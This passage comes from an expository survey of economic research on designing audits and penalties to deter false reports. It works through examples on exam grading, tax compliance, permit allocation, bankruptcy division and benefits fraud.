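| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 48% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 15% | 7% |

A teacher who wants accurate grades and mild penalties has to audit nearly everyone. If the teacher is generous to the weakest students, they have less reason to lie, and many of those audits become unnecessary.

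Real scores are less spread out than this, which helps. For the SAT, the American college admissions test, the rule keeps average overgrading below 5% of the grade while auditing 20% of students, even if a liar's grade can't be cut below zero. Meir and colleagues also apply the rule to American tax brackets from 2013, treating the share of income a taxpayer keeps as the grade. If cheaters lose their whole income, auditing 30% of people is enough to tax everyone correctly. Capping the top rate at 25% reduces the share audited to 14.6%, at an average cost of 0.3% of income.

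The teacher needs to know the maximum penalty but not the distribution of scores. To reach a target for average overgrading, the teacher can set each student's *γ* from the other students' reports, so that no student can influence their own *γ*. In a class of *n* students, average overgrading then exceeds the target by at most 1/*n*, which is half a percentage point for a class of 200.

A real teacher would worry that the rule gives a student who misremembers their score the same grade as a cheat, and that students whose true score is *γ* or less are indifferent between lying and telling the truth unless the teacher audits slightly more often. If students did lie, the teacher would see it in the audits, since the share of audited reports at each grade that are false estimates how many students lied to get that grade.

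The rule breaks down if the repeat exam is noisy. An honest student may do worse the second time and would then get the grade of a cheat. Meir and colleagues therefore ask only that honest students get at least their true competence on average, where competence means their expected score. One rule that achieves this audits a student who reports *t* with probability *t*. The grade is *t* + ¼ without an audit and 2*s* − ¾ with one, where *s* is the new score. If the student's competence is *x*, the average grade comes to

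¼ + 2*tx* − *t*²,

which is highest when *t* equals *x*. Honesty is therefore best even though no single audit can prove a lie.

However, when competence is spread evenly, this rule audits half of the students and overgrades by 0.083 on average. If the repeat exam were exact, the teacher could achieve the same accuracy with the same lowest grade, −¾, by auditing only 11%. An honest student with a competence of 0.8 can also score 0.6 in the audit on a bad day and get a grade of 0.45. Meir and colleagues don't show that their rules for noisy audits are the best possible. They conjecture that if grades cannot go below zero, no rule does better than a mixture of auditing everyone and giving everyone full marks.

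### Taxpayers who report every year

When the same person reports repeatedly, the principal can also use past reports and future treatment to encourage honesty. Ravikumar and Zhang (2011), in *Optimal Auditing and Insurance in a Dynamic Model of Tax Compliance*, study taxpayers who each start with a low income and move permanently to a high one at a random time. The tax authority supports people while their income is low, so someone whose income has risen is tempted to keep reporting a low one. Similarly, an unemployed person who finds a job may be tempted to keep claiming benefits.

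Audits in this model cost money. They always expose someone who is hiding a high income, but they sometimes label an honest low earner as a high earner. Because some of the people it punishes are honest, the authority cannot simply rely on rare audits and enormous penalties.

The best plan runs in cycles. For a fixed period, the authority promises not to audit a taxpayer who keeps reporting a low income. After that, it audits at random moments. If the audit confirms the low income, the taxpayer gets a reward and a new audit-free period begins. If the audit indicates a high income, the taxpayer is worse off from then on and continues to face random audits. Once a taxpayer reports a high income, the authority never audits them again.

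The authority designs its payments so that people have no reason to cheat during an audit-free period. Someone who reports a high income gets a constant standard of living from then on, and the longer they wait to report it, the lower that standard will be. Someone who hides a new job for a year therefore loses more later than they gain during that year.

This threat also harms people whose income is still low, because their support has to fall over time. The authority would rather give a risk-averse person steady support, and the falling path becomes more wasteful as it continues. The cost of an audit stays the same, so an audit is eventually worth paying for. Once an audit has confirmed a low income, the authority can restore the taxpayer's support and start again. It waits before the next audit because there is little to correct immediately after the last one.

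The audit-free period gets shorter if audits become cheaper or the gap between the two incomes widens. In this model, audits are worth using at any cost because the waste from relying on payments alone grows without limit. These results depend on income changes that last. Ravikumar and Zhang contrast their result with a 2005 model by Wang, in which each period's income is independent of the last and the decision to audit doesn't depend on past reports.

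If audits wrongly flag 10% of honest low earners, one in ten is penalized at the first audit of a cycle, and one in a hundred is, by chance, penalized twice in a row. These mistakes also make it harder to tell whether the plan is working, because 10% of audits would indicate a high income even if everyone were honest. If 25% of audits indicated one, about one in six audited taxpayers would be lying. The authority can calculate this share only if it knows the error rate. To design the plan, it must also know how often incomes rise and how much people dislike risk. People with moderate risk aversion need the most frequent audits.

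### Exclusion as the penalty

Ravikumar and Zhang's authority can adjust payments every year, but a food bank that distributes donations cannot, and it may not know how much each of its partners usually needs. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* considers a principal who awards one item in each of *T* rounds to one of *K* agents. An agent's type is now its own value for the item, which lies between 0 and 1 and changes from round to round. The principal wants the item to go to whoever values it most. It can audit the winner afterwards, but it cannot take anything back, and its only penalty is to exclude a liar from all future rounds.

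The penalty for a caught lie is therefore everything the agent expected to gain from future rounds. Suppose the principal audits every winner with probability *p*. A lie gains the agent at most 1 now and forfeits its future gains with probability *p*, so an agent who expects more than 1/*p* from future rounds will be honest. With *K* agents, the principal's *regret*, its total loss over all rounds compared with perfect knowledge, is at most *K*(*K* − 1)/*p*. With five agents, 10,000 rounds and an audit rate of 10%, the principal needs about 1,000 audits and loses at most 200.

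A constant audit rate wastes audits early on, because agents have much more to lose at the start than near the end. If the principal knew the expected value of each agent's remaining rounds, it could set the audit rate to one divided by that value. An agent who gets 0.2 per round on average would face a rate of 0.5% with 1,000 rounds left, 10% with 50 left and 100% with 5 left. After that, even a certain audit doesn't deter a lie, but each agent can be caught only once, which limits the damage.

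The principal doesn't know these values, so the paper's mechanism, *AdaAudit*, estimates how often each agent wins. Agents might try to distort the estimate, so the mechanism lets any of them object. If the estimate for an agent is too high, that agent will be audited too rarely, and its rivals have reason to object. If the estimate is too low, the agent will be audited too often and will object itself. An objection restarts the estimate, and in the meantime the principal audits every win by that agent. This requires the agents to know a good deal about one another, even though the principal knows little.

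AdaAudit has an equilibrium in which regret is at most *K*², however many rounds there are, and the number of audits grows in proportion to *K*³ × log *T*. Because of the logarithm, audits take up a very small share of rounds in the long run, but not in the short run. Suppose five similar agents never value the item at less than 0.5. If the estimates are right, the formula gives about 3,400 audits in 10,000 rounds and about 8,200 in a million, plus those needed for the estimates. A constant audit rate would have to be 80% to guarantee regret of at most 25, which means 8,000 audits in 10,000 rounds and 800,000 in a million. However, the constant rate's guarantee holds in every equilibrium, while AdaAudit's holds in at least one.

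The paper proves that in some cases regret under any mechanism must grow at least in proportion to *K*, and that with too few audits it grows almost as fast as the square root of *T*. These results hold even if the principal knows the distributions, because the penalty is so limited.

AdaAudit works well when all agents can distort an audit by up to the same amount, because they all exaggerate by that amount and their ranking stays the same. Random mistakes do more harm, since one wrong result can permanently exclude an honest agent. In the example with a million rounds, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about eight wrong results, enough in the worst case to exclude all five agents. The paper's bound on regret then grows with the error rate times the number of rounds. A food bank would do better to let excluded partners appeal, although shorter exclusions deter less and would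 require more audits.

Lies near the end are part of the equilibrium, so catching one then doesn't suggest failure. Frequent exclusions while agents still have much to lose would suggest failure, as would constant objections to the estimates.

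## Many prizes, few auditors and group decisions

In most of the models so far, the principal could always buy one more audit. A government office is more likely to have a team of auditors that it cannot enlarge at short notice. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* studies a principal with *m* identical prizes and *k* free audits, where *k* is smaller than *m*. The model could apply to a government with a limited number of work permits for skilled immigrants and too few staff to check every successful applicant.

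### More prizes than audits

If the government gave the permits to the applicants with the highest reports, it could not audit every winner. A weak applicant would claim to be strong and hope the auditor checked someone else.

Suppose a government has two permits to award, three applicants and one audit, and each applicant's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A safe plan is to audit the highest report, give that applicant a permit if the report is true, and draw lots between the other two for the second permit. Lying can't help anyone, but the second permit goes to the weakest applicant half the time. The plan also deters lying more than it needs to, because weak applicants have a good chance in the draw and would lose it if the auditor caught them lying. The government can therefore award the second permit on merit some of the time.

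The best rule has two stages. The first, the merit stage, uses two cutoffs, about 0.35 and 0.45 in this example. Applicants above the higher cutoff get a permit if their reports are among the *m* highest, here the top two. Applicants between the cutoffs get one only if their reports are among the *k* highest, here the top one. The government audits *k* of these winners and gives nothing to a liar. In the second stage, it allocates any remaining permits by lottery among those who have not won. Applicants between the cutoffs need better odds in the lottery than those below the lower cutoff, because they enter it less often.

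| Rule | Average total value of the two winners |
|---|---|
| Draw lots for both permits | 1.000 |
| Audit the highest report, draw lots for the second permit | 1.125 |
| Merit above a single cutoff of 0.41, lottery below | 1.222 |
| Two cutoffs, at 0.35 and 0.45 | 1.223 |
| See every type for free | 1.250 |

The second cutoff adds so little here that an office could reasonably leave it out. A second audit would let the government check both winners and reach 1.250, but it would add only 0.027, compared with 0.223 for the first. The paper leaves open how many audits a principal should buy in advance.

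Honesty is an equilibrium because lying doesn't improve an applicant's chance of winning. For example, an honest applicant worth less than 0.35 can win only in the lottery, and does so 34.8% of the time. A false report of 0.8 would be among the top two 96% of the time, but if the government audits that report 61% of the time, the liar wins only 35% of the time, which is no better than the lottery. The lottery therefore lets a single auditor deter lies. The best guarantee is at least (*m* − *k*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of applicants, and this bound is one third here.

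However, the rule is not ex post incentive compatible. Suppose the weak applicant learns that both rivals are worth more than 0.45, which happens 30% of the time. Both permits will go to the rivals in the merit stage, so an honest report is certain to lose. A high enough false report would put the applicant in the top two, and some such lie could succeed because the government can't audit both winners. Applicants who don't know their rivals' types stay honest because the lottery gives them about a 50% chance in the other 70% of cases.

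The favoured-agent rule for a single prize didn't have this weakness, because the principal could audit every claim that mattered. Here the government must keep the strength of the field secret until all the reports are in.

### Benefits that come in amounts

A principal that can vary how much each agent gets, instead of only granting or refusing a permit, has another way to discourage lies. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, use the example of a regulator that gives firms free permits to emit carbon. Every firm wants as many as possible. The regulator's ideal amount for each firm, called the firm's type, depends on costs that only the firm knows. The regulator has no fixed total to divide, so the firms compete only for its auditors' time.

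The best rule guarantees every firm a basic amount *θ*. A firm that asks for *θ* or less gets *θ* without an audit. A firm that asks for a larger amount *t* faces an audit with probability *Q*(*t*). It gets *t* in full if the audit confirms the request and nothing if the audit exposes a lie. If there is no audit, it gets

*θ* / (1 − *Q*(*t*)),

which is usually less than it asked for. A liar escapes the audit with probability 1 − *Q*(*t*), so every false request above *θ* is worth exactly *θ* on average. If one lie were worth less than the others, the regulator could audit that request less often or cut it by less.

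The table shows the result for two firms and one audit, when each firm's ideal amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With the loss measure Brzustowski and Erlanson use in this example, *θ* is about 0.16.

| Ideal amount | Chance of an audit | Amount after an audit | Amount without an audit | Average amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% | no audits | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.30 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
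| 0.50 | 59% | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 77% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

As with Border and Sobel's rebates, an honest firm benefits from being audited. Two honest firms that each need 0.80 may therefore get different amounts if only one is audited. Brzustowski and Erlanson acknowledge that this may look unfair, but point out that some people defend lotteries for research grants as a step towards fairness. The gap is also modest in this example, where every unaudited firm that asks for more than about 0.36 gets 0.11 less than it asked for.

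A cap on audits does the most harm in a small office. With two firms and one auditor, two large requests may arrive together, or none. With a thousand firms and 500 audits, the share of large requests hardly varies, so the regulator can plan for it. Brzustowski and Erlanson show that, as the numbers of firms and audits grow, the cap comes to have the same effect as a constant price per audit, so the models with priced audits are a limiting case of theirs. It also follows that offices with similar firms can only gain by pooling their auditors.

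They use the limiting case to compare random audits with the best deterministic rule, which Halac and Yared derived in 2020. If an audit costs about 0.13, the deterministic rule audits every request above 0.5 and gives all other firms 0.18. The best random rule audits 37% of firms instead of 50% and lowers the regulator's total loss from audits and wrong amounts by about 23%.

### Claims on a fixed sum

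When the total is fixed, one claimant's gain reduces what is left for the others. Ertemel (2026), in *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards*, asks which way of dividing a fixed sum requires the fewest audits. The model resembles asbestos compensation trusts, which pay scheduled amounts on standard medical evidence and review additional circumstances individually. Every claimant has proof of a basic claim, and some are entitled to a higher one. The money covers all the basic claims but wouldn't cover a high claim from everyone. If an audit exposes a false high claim, the authority treats it as a basic claim and imposes a penalty.

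Ertemel compares all the rules that never pay people more than they claim, pay out as much of the money as the claims allow, and treat equal claims equally. One is *proportional division*, which pays everyone the same fraction of their claim. Another is *constrained equal awards*, which pays each claim in full up to a common cap, set so that the payments use up the money.

Suppose two claimants, A and B, share 3. A basic claim is 1, a high claim is 3 and the penalty is 1. If only A makes a high claim, constrained equal awards gives A 2 and B 1. A would have received 1 with a basic claim, so lying gains 1 if there is no audit. If audited, A would lose that gain and incur the penalty, so the authority has to audit half of the time to deter the lie. Proportional division gives A 2.25 and B only 0.75, so A gains more by lying.

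If both claimants make high claims, each gets 1.5 under either rule. A claimant who switched to a basic claim would get 1 under constrained equal awards but only 0.75 under proportional division, so a claimant gives up more by being honest under proportional division.

| High claims | Rule | Gain from a false high claim | Audit rate for each high claim | Expected number of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
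| One | Constrained equal awards | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| One | Proportional | 1.25 | at least 56% | at least 0.56 |
| Two | Constrained equal awards | 0.50 | 33% | 0.67 |
| Two | Proportional | 0.75 | at least 43% | at least 0.86 |

No rule in the comparison can pay a basic claimant more than the basic claim. The constrained equal awards rule pays that claim in full, which leaves as little as possible for people who claim more. Ertemel proves that it is the only rule that minimizes expected audits for every possible set of reports. This holds for any penalty and any number of people entitled to the high claim.

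The authority also has to coordinate its audits. When both claims are high, it should audit both a third of the time and neither the rest of the time. Suppose instead that it audits each claim independently a third of the time, and that both claimants are lying. When it catches only B, A's award rises from 1.5 to 2. This makes A's lie worth 1.11 on average, more than the 1 A would get by being honest. If the authority audits both or neither, the lie is worth exactly 1 on average.

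The proof covers only two possible claims and perfect audits, and it assumes that claimants don't pay for the evidence. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, study claimants who do pay and find that both rules then fail. Suppose two people have true claims of 3 on an estate of 3. Under constrained equal awards, each gets 1.5, and either would still get 1.5 after claiming only 1.5. If proof costs anything, neither will prove more than 1.5.

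For two claimants, Zumer and colleagues recommend the *contested garment rule* from the Talmud. As long as the claims exceed the estate, each extra dollar a person claims, up to the size of the estate, raises their award by 50 cents. Claimants then report the truth if proving a true dollar costs them at most 50 cents and supporting a false one costs at least 50 cents. Zumer and colleagues show that no reasonably smooth rule keeps reports truthful over a wider range of costs. Constrained equal awards therefore suits an authority that pays for its own audits, but not a court where the parties pay for proof.

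### Yes-or-no decisions by a group

Sometimes one decision affects everyone. For example, a chief executive may have to decide on an investment that helps some divisions and harms others, using information from board members who have a stake in the outcome. The executive can pay consultants to check what a board member says. Erlanson and Kleiner model this as a choice between a new policy and the status quo, without payments to the agents.

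An agent's type is now how much their information adds to the policy's value for the principal. It is usually positive for supporters and negative for opponents. A principal who could see all the types would adopt the policy whenever the types' sum was positive.

The best rule works like a vote. Agents can cast an ordinary vote for or against the policy, which has a fixed weight. An agent with strong information can instead make a specific claim, which counts for the claimed value minus the cost of auditing it. The principal adopts the policy if the total weight in favour exceeds the total weight against. It audits a claim only if the claim is *decisive*, meaning that the claimant's side wins but would have lost if the claimant had cast an ordinary vote.

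Suppose three board members have types between −16 and 16, an audit costs 2 and an ordinary vote has a weight of 6. A specific claim then helps only a member whose type is above 8 or below −8.

| Types of A, B and C | Weights | Total | Decision | Who is audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, −4, −5 | 13, −6, −6 | 1 | Adopt | A |
| 13, −4, −5 | 11, −6, −6 | −1 | Status quo | No one |
| 15, −4, −12 | 13, −6, −10 | −3 | Status quo | C |
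| 15, 3, −12 | 13, 6, −10 | 9 | Adopt | No one |

In the first row, A's side would have lost by 12 to 6 if A had cast an ordinary vote, so the executive audits A. In the last row, A's side would still have won by 12 to 10, so the executive has no reason to check A's claim.

In the second row, the executive rejects a policy worth 4, which is more than the cost of an audit. If A claimed 15 to get the policy adopted, that claim would be decisive, so the executive would audit it, discover the lie and keep the status quo. Any lie that would change the outcome in the liar's favour triggers an audit, so the rule is ex post incentive compatible, like the favoured-agent rule.

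The discount for audit costs exists because the principal pays for an audit whenever a claim decides the outcome. The baseline weight gives agents with weak information some influence without having to lie. If only the very weakest type of supporter had the least influence, the principal could give that type more influence with almost no effect on its decisions, and could then audit every stronger claim less often. The best rule therefore always treats a group of weak types alike.

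For two agents, the best baseline weight solves the same equation as the threshold for a favoured applicant. If supporters' types are spread evenly from 0 to 16 and an audit costs 2, the weight is 6. With three or more agents, no such simple formula exists, because one agent's weight affects how often the others are decisive. The weight of 6 in the table is therefore only illustrative.

Erlanson and Kleiner apply their results to the European Commission's reviews of large mergers, in which companies claim that merging will make them more efficient. The Commission could credit every merger with a standard efficiency gain without requiring documents, and discount claims that are expensive to check. Before checking any claim, it could also work out which ones would change its decision.

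### Designing audits without knowing the odds

The cutoffs and weights above depend on how common each type is. A ministry that chooses a hospital site once a decade has little evidence of these frequencies. Bayrak and colleagues therefore look for the rule that guarantees the highest average payoff across all distributions the principal considers possible. They find a favoured-agent rule for each of three levels of knowledge.

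In one example, A's project is worth between 1 and 6, with an average between 4 and 5. B's project is worth between 0 and 10, with an average between 3 and 7. Auditing either project costs 2. The funder should favour A in all three cases, but the threshold B's net value must reach varies.

| What the funder knows | Threshold | Report B needs | Guaranteed average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ranges | 1, A's lowest possible value | Above 3 | 1 |
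| Ranges and limits on the averages | 6, A's highest possible value | 8 or more | 4 |
| The same, and that the types are independent | 4, A's lowest possible average | Above 6 | 4 |

Unlike in the original model, neither the favoured applicant nor the threshold depends on audit costs.

The threshold is highest in the second case because a strong report from B may mean that A is strong too. Suppose that half of the time A is worth 6 and B 7.5, and the other half A is worth 2 and B nothing. With a threshold of 4, the funder would give B the prize in the good case and get 5.5 after paying for the audit, although A was worth 6. It would average 3.75, less than the 4 it would average by always giving A the prize. Bayrak and colleagues think related types are common in practice. For example, start-ups seeking money from the same investor often depend on the same trends.

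The funder could secure all three guarantees by giving A the prize without reading any reports. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a funder who knows only the applicants' averages gets the best guarantee by choosing the applicant with the highest average. Audits therefore don't improve the worst case and help only in better ones. Many rules have the same guarantee, so Bayrak and colleagues choose among them by requiring that no other rule does at least as well under every possible distribution and better under at least one. For some pairs of applicants, no single favoured-agent rule passes this test both with and without independence, so the funder needs to know whether independence holds.

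They also ran a numerical test with two applicants, starting from a plausible guess about the distribution and mixing in a growing share of a different one. The rules based on averages did better than a rule tailored to the guess, even when that share was small. The version that assumes independence was nearly as good as the tailored rule when the guess was exactly right, but it fell behind the more cautious version once strongly related types made up more than about a quarter of the mixture. The test covers only one pair of applicants, and a real funder could also be wrong about the limits on the averages.

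### How much the applicants know

Applicants may not know their own types. For instance, a start-up may know its prospects only from a consultant's study. Chen and colleagues ask what happens if someone can choose how much such a study reveals. The principal knows how informative the study is but not what the applicant learned from it. An audit reveals only what the applicant learned.

Suppose again that a single applicant's project is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 and that an audit costs 0.08, but that keeping the prize is worth 0.6 to the principal. The applicant then needs an audited report of at least 0.68 to win. An applicant who knows the project's exact value therefore wins 32% of the time, and the principal gains 0.051 on average compared with always keeping the prize.

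Now suppose the study shows only whether the project is worth more than 0.36. Projects above that level are worth 0.68 on average, just enough to cover the value of the prize and the cost of the audit. If the principal breaks this tie in the applicant's favor, the applicant wins 64% of the time, twice as often as before, and the principal gains nothing on average.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with a single applicant, the information that is best for the applicant is always the worst for the principal. This is surprising because both gain when a good project wins. But information that is worst for the principal isn't always best for the applicant. If the applicant in the example knew nothing, the principal would again gain nothing, but it would keep the prize and the applicant would never win.

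With several applicants, the information that is best for them as a group need not be the worst for the principal. Suppose two applicants, A and B, have projects like the one above, and the prize is worth only 0.4 to the principal. If neither knows anything about their own project, the principal gives one of them the prize without an audit and gets 0.5 on average. If B learns the exact value of their project, the principal can favour A and audit B's claims above 0.58, which raises the principal's average to about 0.588. One of the applicants always wins in both cases, so they do equally well as a group.

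With a single applicant, the principal does at least as well when the applicant is fully informed as when the applicant knows less, but it may still have no reason to pay for a study. If keeping the prize is worth only 0.3, the principal does best to skip the audit whatever the applicant knows. If keeping the prize is worth 0.6 and the applicant would otherwise know nothing, a study that reveals the project's exact value is worth up to 0.051 to the principal.

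## Setting audit rates when payments and penalties are already fixed

The regulator in Brzustowski and Erlanson's model can give a firm fewer permits than it asked for, and Border and Sobel's principal can send refunds to honest taxpayers. A benefits office can rarely do either, because the law usually lets it choose only its audit rates.

With fixed payments, the office can also no longer assume that honest reports are best. Suppose that people who are due 1 could get away with claiming 2. A designer who can choose the payments could give 2 to everyone who reports 1 and get the same result without any lies, which is why the earlier models can be limited to honest reports without ruling out a better result. An office that must pay 1 for a report of 1 has to either deter these people from lying or let them lie.

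Das and colleagues study this choice under their assumption that agents settle on the worst equilibrium for the principal.

| | Loans, insurance and taxes | Prizes and permits without payments | Fixed payments and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the principal designs | Payments and audits | Who gets what, and audits | Audit rates only |
| Must everyone be honest? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equilibrium assumed | The honest one | The honest one | The worst one for the principal |
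| What the design maximises | Revenue after audit costs, or the agent's welfare for a given return to the lender | Value of the decision, minus audit costs | The principal's payoff or social welfare, after audit costs |

### Who lies under a given plan

An agent who falsely reports *k* receives pay(*k*) − *p*(*k*) × pen(*k*) on average, whatever their true type, so all liars prefer the same lie. Let *u* be the average payoff from that lie. Agents lie if they are due less than *u* and tell the truth if they are due more.

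Suppose three claims pay 1, 2 and 3, with penalties of 2, 3 and 4, and the office audits 10% of the claims for 2 and 40% of the claims for 3. A false claim for 2 is worth 1.7 on average, and a false claim for 3 is worth 1.4. People who are due 1 therefore claim 2, and everyone else is honest. The office audits claims for 3 most often even though all of them are true, because people would falsely claim 3 if it stopped.

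The model has many agents, none of whom can affect the overall mix of reports. The penalty for a false claim is always at least as large as the payment, so an agent who is certain to be audited has no reason to lie.

### Why there may be no best plan

In one of Das and colleagues' examples, half of the agents are due 1 and half are due 2. The penalties are 3 for a false low claim and 4 for a false high one, and an audit costs 1. Before payments and audit costs, an honest low type is worth 3 to the principal, an honest high type is worth 4, and an agent who lies is worth nothing.

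Only the audit rate for high claims matters, since no one gains from a false low claim. The critical rate is (2 − 1)/4, or one quarter. If the rate *p* is above that, everyone is honest, and the principal makes 2 on each low type and 2 − *p* on each high type, for an average of 2 − *p*/2. If the rate is below one quarter, the low types lie. Each of them costs the principal 2 but brings in 3*p* from penalties, net of audit costs, so the average falls to *p*.

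Auditing exactly 25% of high claims would give the principal 15/8, or 1.875, if low types reported honestly. But at that rate low types are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and in the worst equilibrium they all lie, so the principal gets only 0.25. At 26% the principal gets 1.87, and at 25.1% it gets 1.8745. It can always gain slightly more by lowering the rate closer to 25%, but it never reaches 1.875.

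This hardly matters in practice, because each percentage point of auditing above the critical rate lowers the principal's payoff by only 0.005, whereas falling just short of that rate lowers it by more than 1.6. An office that is unsure how much its penalties hurt should therefore audit somewhat more than the formula requires.

### When to let people lie

Deterrence can cost more than it saves when few people are tempted to lie. If only 5 of every 100 agents in the two-type example are low types, keeping them honest requires auditing about 24 of the 95 true high claims, which costs about 24. Each lie costs the principal 4, so letting all five lie costs 20. With these payoffs, the principal should not audit when low types make up less than about 6% of the agents.

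With three types, the principal can also deter some lies and accept others. Das and colleagues ran a simulation with payments of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3, penalties of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and an audit cost of 0.7. Honest agents are worth 0.5, 1.4 and 3.0 to the principal, and liars are worth nothing. The table applies these numbers to 100 agents, with 5 low types, 90 middle types and 5 high types.

| Plan | Audits | Lies | Principal's total payoff |
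|---|---|---|---|
| Deter every lie | 41 | 0 | 34.8 |
| Let the low types make the middle claim | 2 | 5 | 57.3 |
| Never audit, so everyone makes the highest claim | 0 | 95 | −115 |

The second plan is best because it stops all audits of middle claims, which are nearly all true. The principal still audits about 36% of the highest claims, because without those audits the middle types would start lying too.

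The simulations covered every possible mix of the three types. When most agents are low types, the principal should keep everyone honest. When most are high types, it should let everyone make the highest claim. When most are middle types, it should let the low types make the middle claim.

A principal that maximises *social welfare*, the sum of its own payoff and the agents' payoffs, should tolerate more lies than one that maximises only its own payoff. Payments and penalties cancel out of this sum because what one party pays, the other receives. When a low type makes the middle claim in this example, the principal loses 0.5 in value and 0.5 in overpayment, but social welfare falls only by the 0.5 in value.

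Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, give another reason to accept some lies: the same penalty hurts some people more than others. Suppose everyone gains 100 from a lie and would lose between 200 and 1,000 if caught, with all amounts equally likely. An audit rate of 20% deters everyone who would lose at least 500, or 62.5% of people. Raising the rate to 30% deters another 21%, and raising it to 40% deters another 10%. To deter everyone, the principal would have to audit half of the claims, and deterring the last few people may not be worth the cost of the extra audits. Some remaining fraud therefore doesn't prove that an audit plan has failed.

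### How to find the best plan

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of types, but Das and colleagues' algorithm compares only about *m*² plans for *m* types. Some of their simulations have 200 types, for which it compares about 40,000 plans.

In each of these plans, the principal first chooses the lowest type that tells the truth and the claim that every lower type makes. It then sets the audit rate for that claim so that the lie is worth *u*. It audits other tempting claims slightly more often than would make them worth *u* too, so liars have only one best lie. The extra auditing costs almost nothing and leaves the agents no choice of equilibrium.

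The principal still has to choose *u*. In the three-type example, only the low types lie whenever *u* is between 0.3 and 0.8. A higher *u* means lower audit rates, which saves money on honest agents but recovers less from liars. Both effects are proportional to the change in *u*, so the principal's payoff either rises or falls steadily over the whole range. The algorithm therefore only needs to check a value just inside each end.

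The audit rates in these plans depend on the payments and penalties, and the cost of an audit affects only the choice of plan. When Das and colleagues raised the audit cost from 0.6 to 0.9 in one simulation, the best audit rates stayed the same, but the principal's payoff fell. Higher penalties allow lower audit rates, so they never hurt the principal in this model.

Once the low types are making the middle claim, raising the middle payment gives both low and middle types less reason to make the highest claim. The principal can then audit the highest claims less often, which increases social welfare.

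### Lies that amount to a minimum payment

Das and colleagues also asked how much it helps to divide claims into finer categories. They placed agents evenly between 0 and 1, with an agent at *x* due 1 + 2*x*. The penalty was 2 more than the payment, and an audit cost 2.5. A lie reduced the principal's payoff by the overpayment plus the distance between the agent's true and claimed positions. As the number of categories rose from 2 to 200, the principal's payoff improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

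With extremely fine categories, the best plans work out as follows:

| Plan | Share of agents who lie | Audit rate for the highest claim | Principal's payoff | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deter every lie | 0% | 40% | 0.42 | 2.42 |
| Best for the principal | 28% | 29% | 0.59 | 2.67 |
| Best for social welfare | 53% | 19% | 0.46 | 2.74 |

Under the second plan, the 28% of agents who are due the least all claim about 1.56. The principal never audits that claim, and audits higher claims at rates that rise gradually with the amount claimed. This in effect sets a minimum payment of about 1.56, much like the guaranteed grade in Meir and colleagues' rule for exams, except that agents who are due less have to lie to get it.

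This would be hard to defend in a real benefits programme. Some people tell the truth even when lying would get them more money, and they would receive less than neighbours with the same entitlement who lied. The model doesn't include such people. A legislature that saw these results could write the minimum payment into the law, so that people who would have lied could get the same money without lying.

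### Learning the rates from experience

Which candidate plan is best depends on how common each type of agent is. The plans themselves don't depend on this, so a principal that doesn't know the frequencies can try the plans and track the results. Das and colleagues use a standard learning method called EXP3, in which the principal picks a plan at random each round. The principal gradually shifts the odds towards plans that have done well but keeps trying the others in case the mix of agents changes.

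The benchmark for the principal's total payoff is that of the best single plan in hindsight. After *T* rounds, the shortfall is at most proportional to *m* × √(*T* × log *m*), so the bound on the average shortfall per round halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples. A fixed safety margin above the critical rates would reduce the principal's payoff in every round, so the principal halves the margin each time, which keeps the total loss from it small however long the process lasts.

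The guarantee holds however the mix of types changes, but it takes a long time to become useful. With three types, the bound in the proof is no better than the worst possible result until about 200 rounds have passed, or four years of weekly claims. The method uses audit findings only through their effect on the total payoff, and an office could probably learn faster by using the findings directly. The method also assumes that agents know the new audit rates in every round, although real claimants might take months to notice a change.

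### Spending a fixed number of audits

An office with a fixed staff may not be able to deter every lie. Suppose again that the payments are 1, 2 and 3 and the penalties are 2, 3 and 4, and that out of 100 claimants, 50 are due 1, 30 are due 2 and 20 are due 3. To keep everyone honest, the office has to audit a third of the claims for 2 and half of the claims for 3, which takes 10 audits of each, or 20 in total.

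If the office can carry out only 10 audits, it can at least make the best lie as unattractive as possible. It should start by auditing claims for 3, because lying is most tempting there. Auditing a quarter of these claims takes 5 audits and reduces the value of a false claim for 3 to 2, the same as a false claim for 2 without audits. After that, the office has to raise the audit rates for both claims together, because liars would switch to whichever claim was more attractive.

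| Audits | Rate for claims of 2 | Rate for claims of 3 | Most that someone due 1 can gain by lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 15 | 2/9 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| 20 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

The first 5 audits reduce the gain as much as the next 15, and they also remove any reason for people due 2 to claim 3. If the office instead spread 10 audits evenly over all claims for 2 or 3, someone due 1 could still gain 1.2.

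However, a smaller gain from lying doesn't necessarily mean fewer lies. In the model, people lie for a gain of 2/3 as readily as for a gain of 2, so the second 5 audits would deter no one. Those audits help only if some people dislike lying enough to resist a small gain, which seems likely.

The table also assumes that claims match what people are due. If all 50 people who are due 1 claimed 2 instead, there would be 80 claims for 2, and the rates in the third row would require about 16 audits instead of 10. The office would then have to adjust its rates to the claims it received.

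*Combatting Fraud in Artificial Currency Based Government Benefits Programs* (2024) applies a model with an audit budget to federal transit benefits in Washington, D.C. It judges each plan by the equilibrium that is worst for the administrator, which it finds by linear programming. With a suitable budget, the audits save at least as much in excess payments as they cost. In some numerical experiments, they cut the total cost by several orders of magnitude compared with a programme that has no auditing authority and whose users lie whenever they would gain from it. Given that baseline, the savings in a real programme would probably be smaller.

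### Applicants with scores

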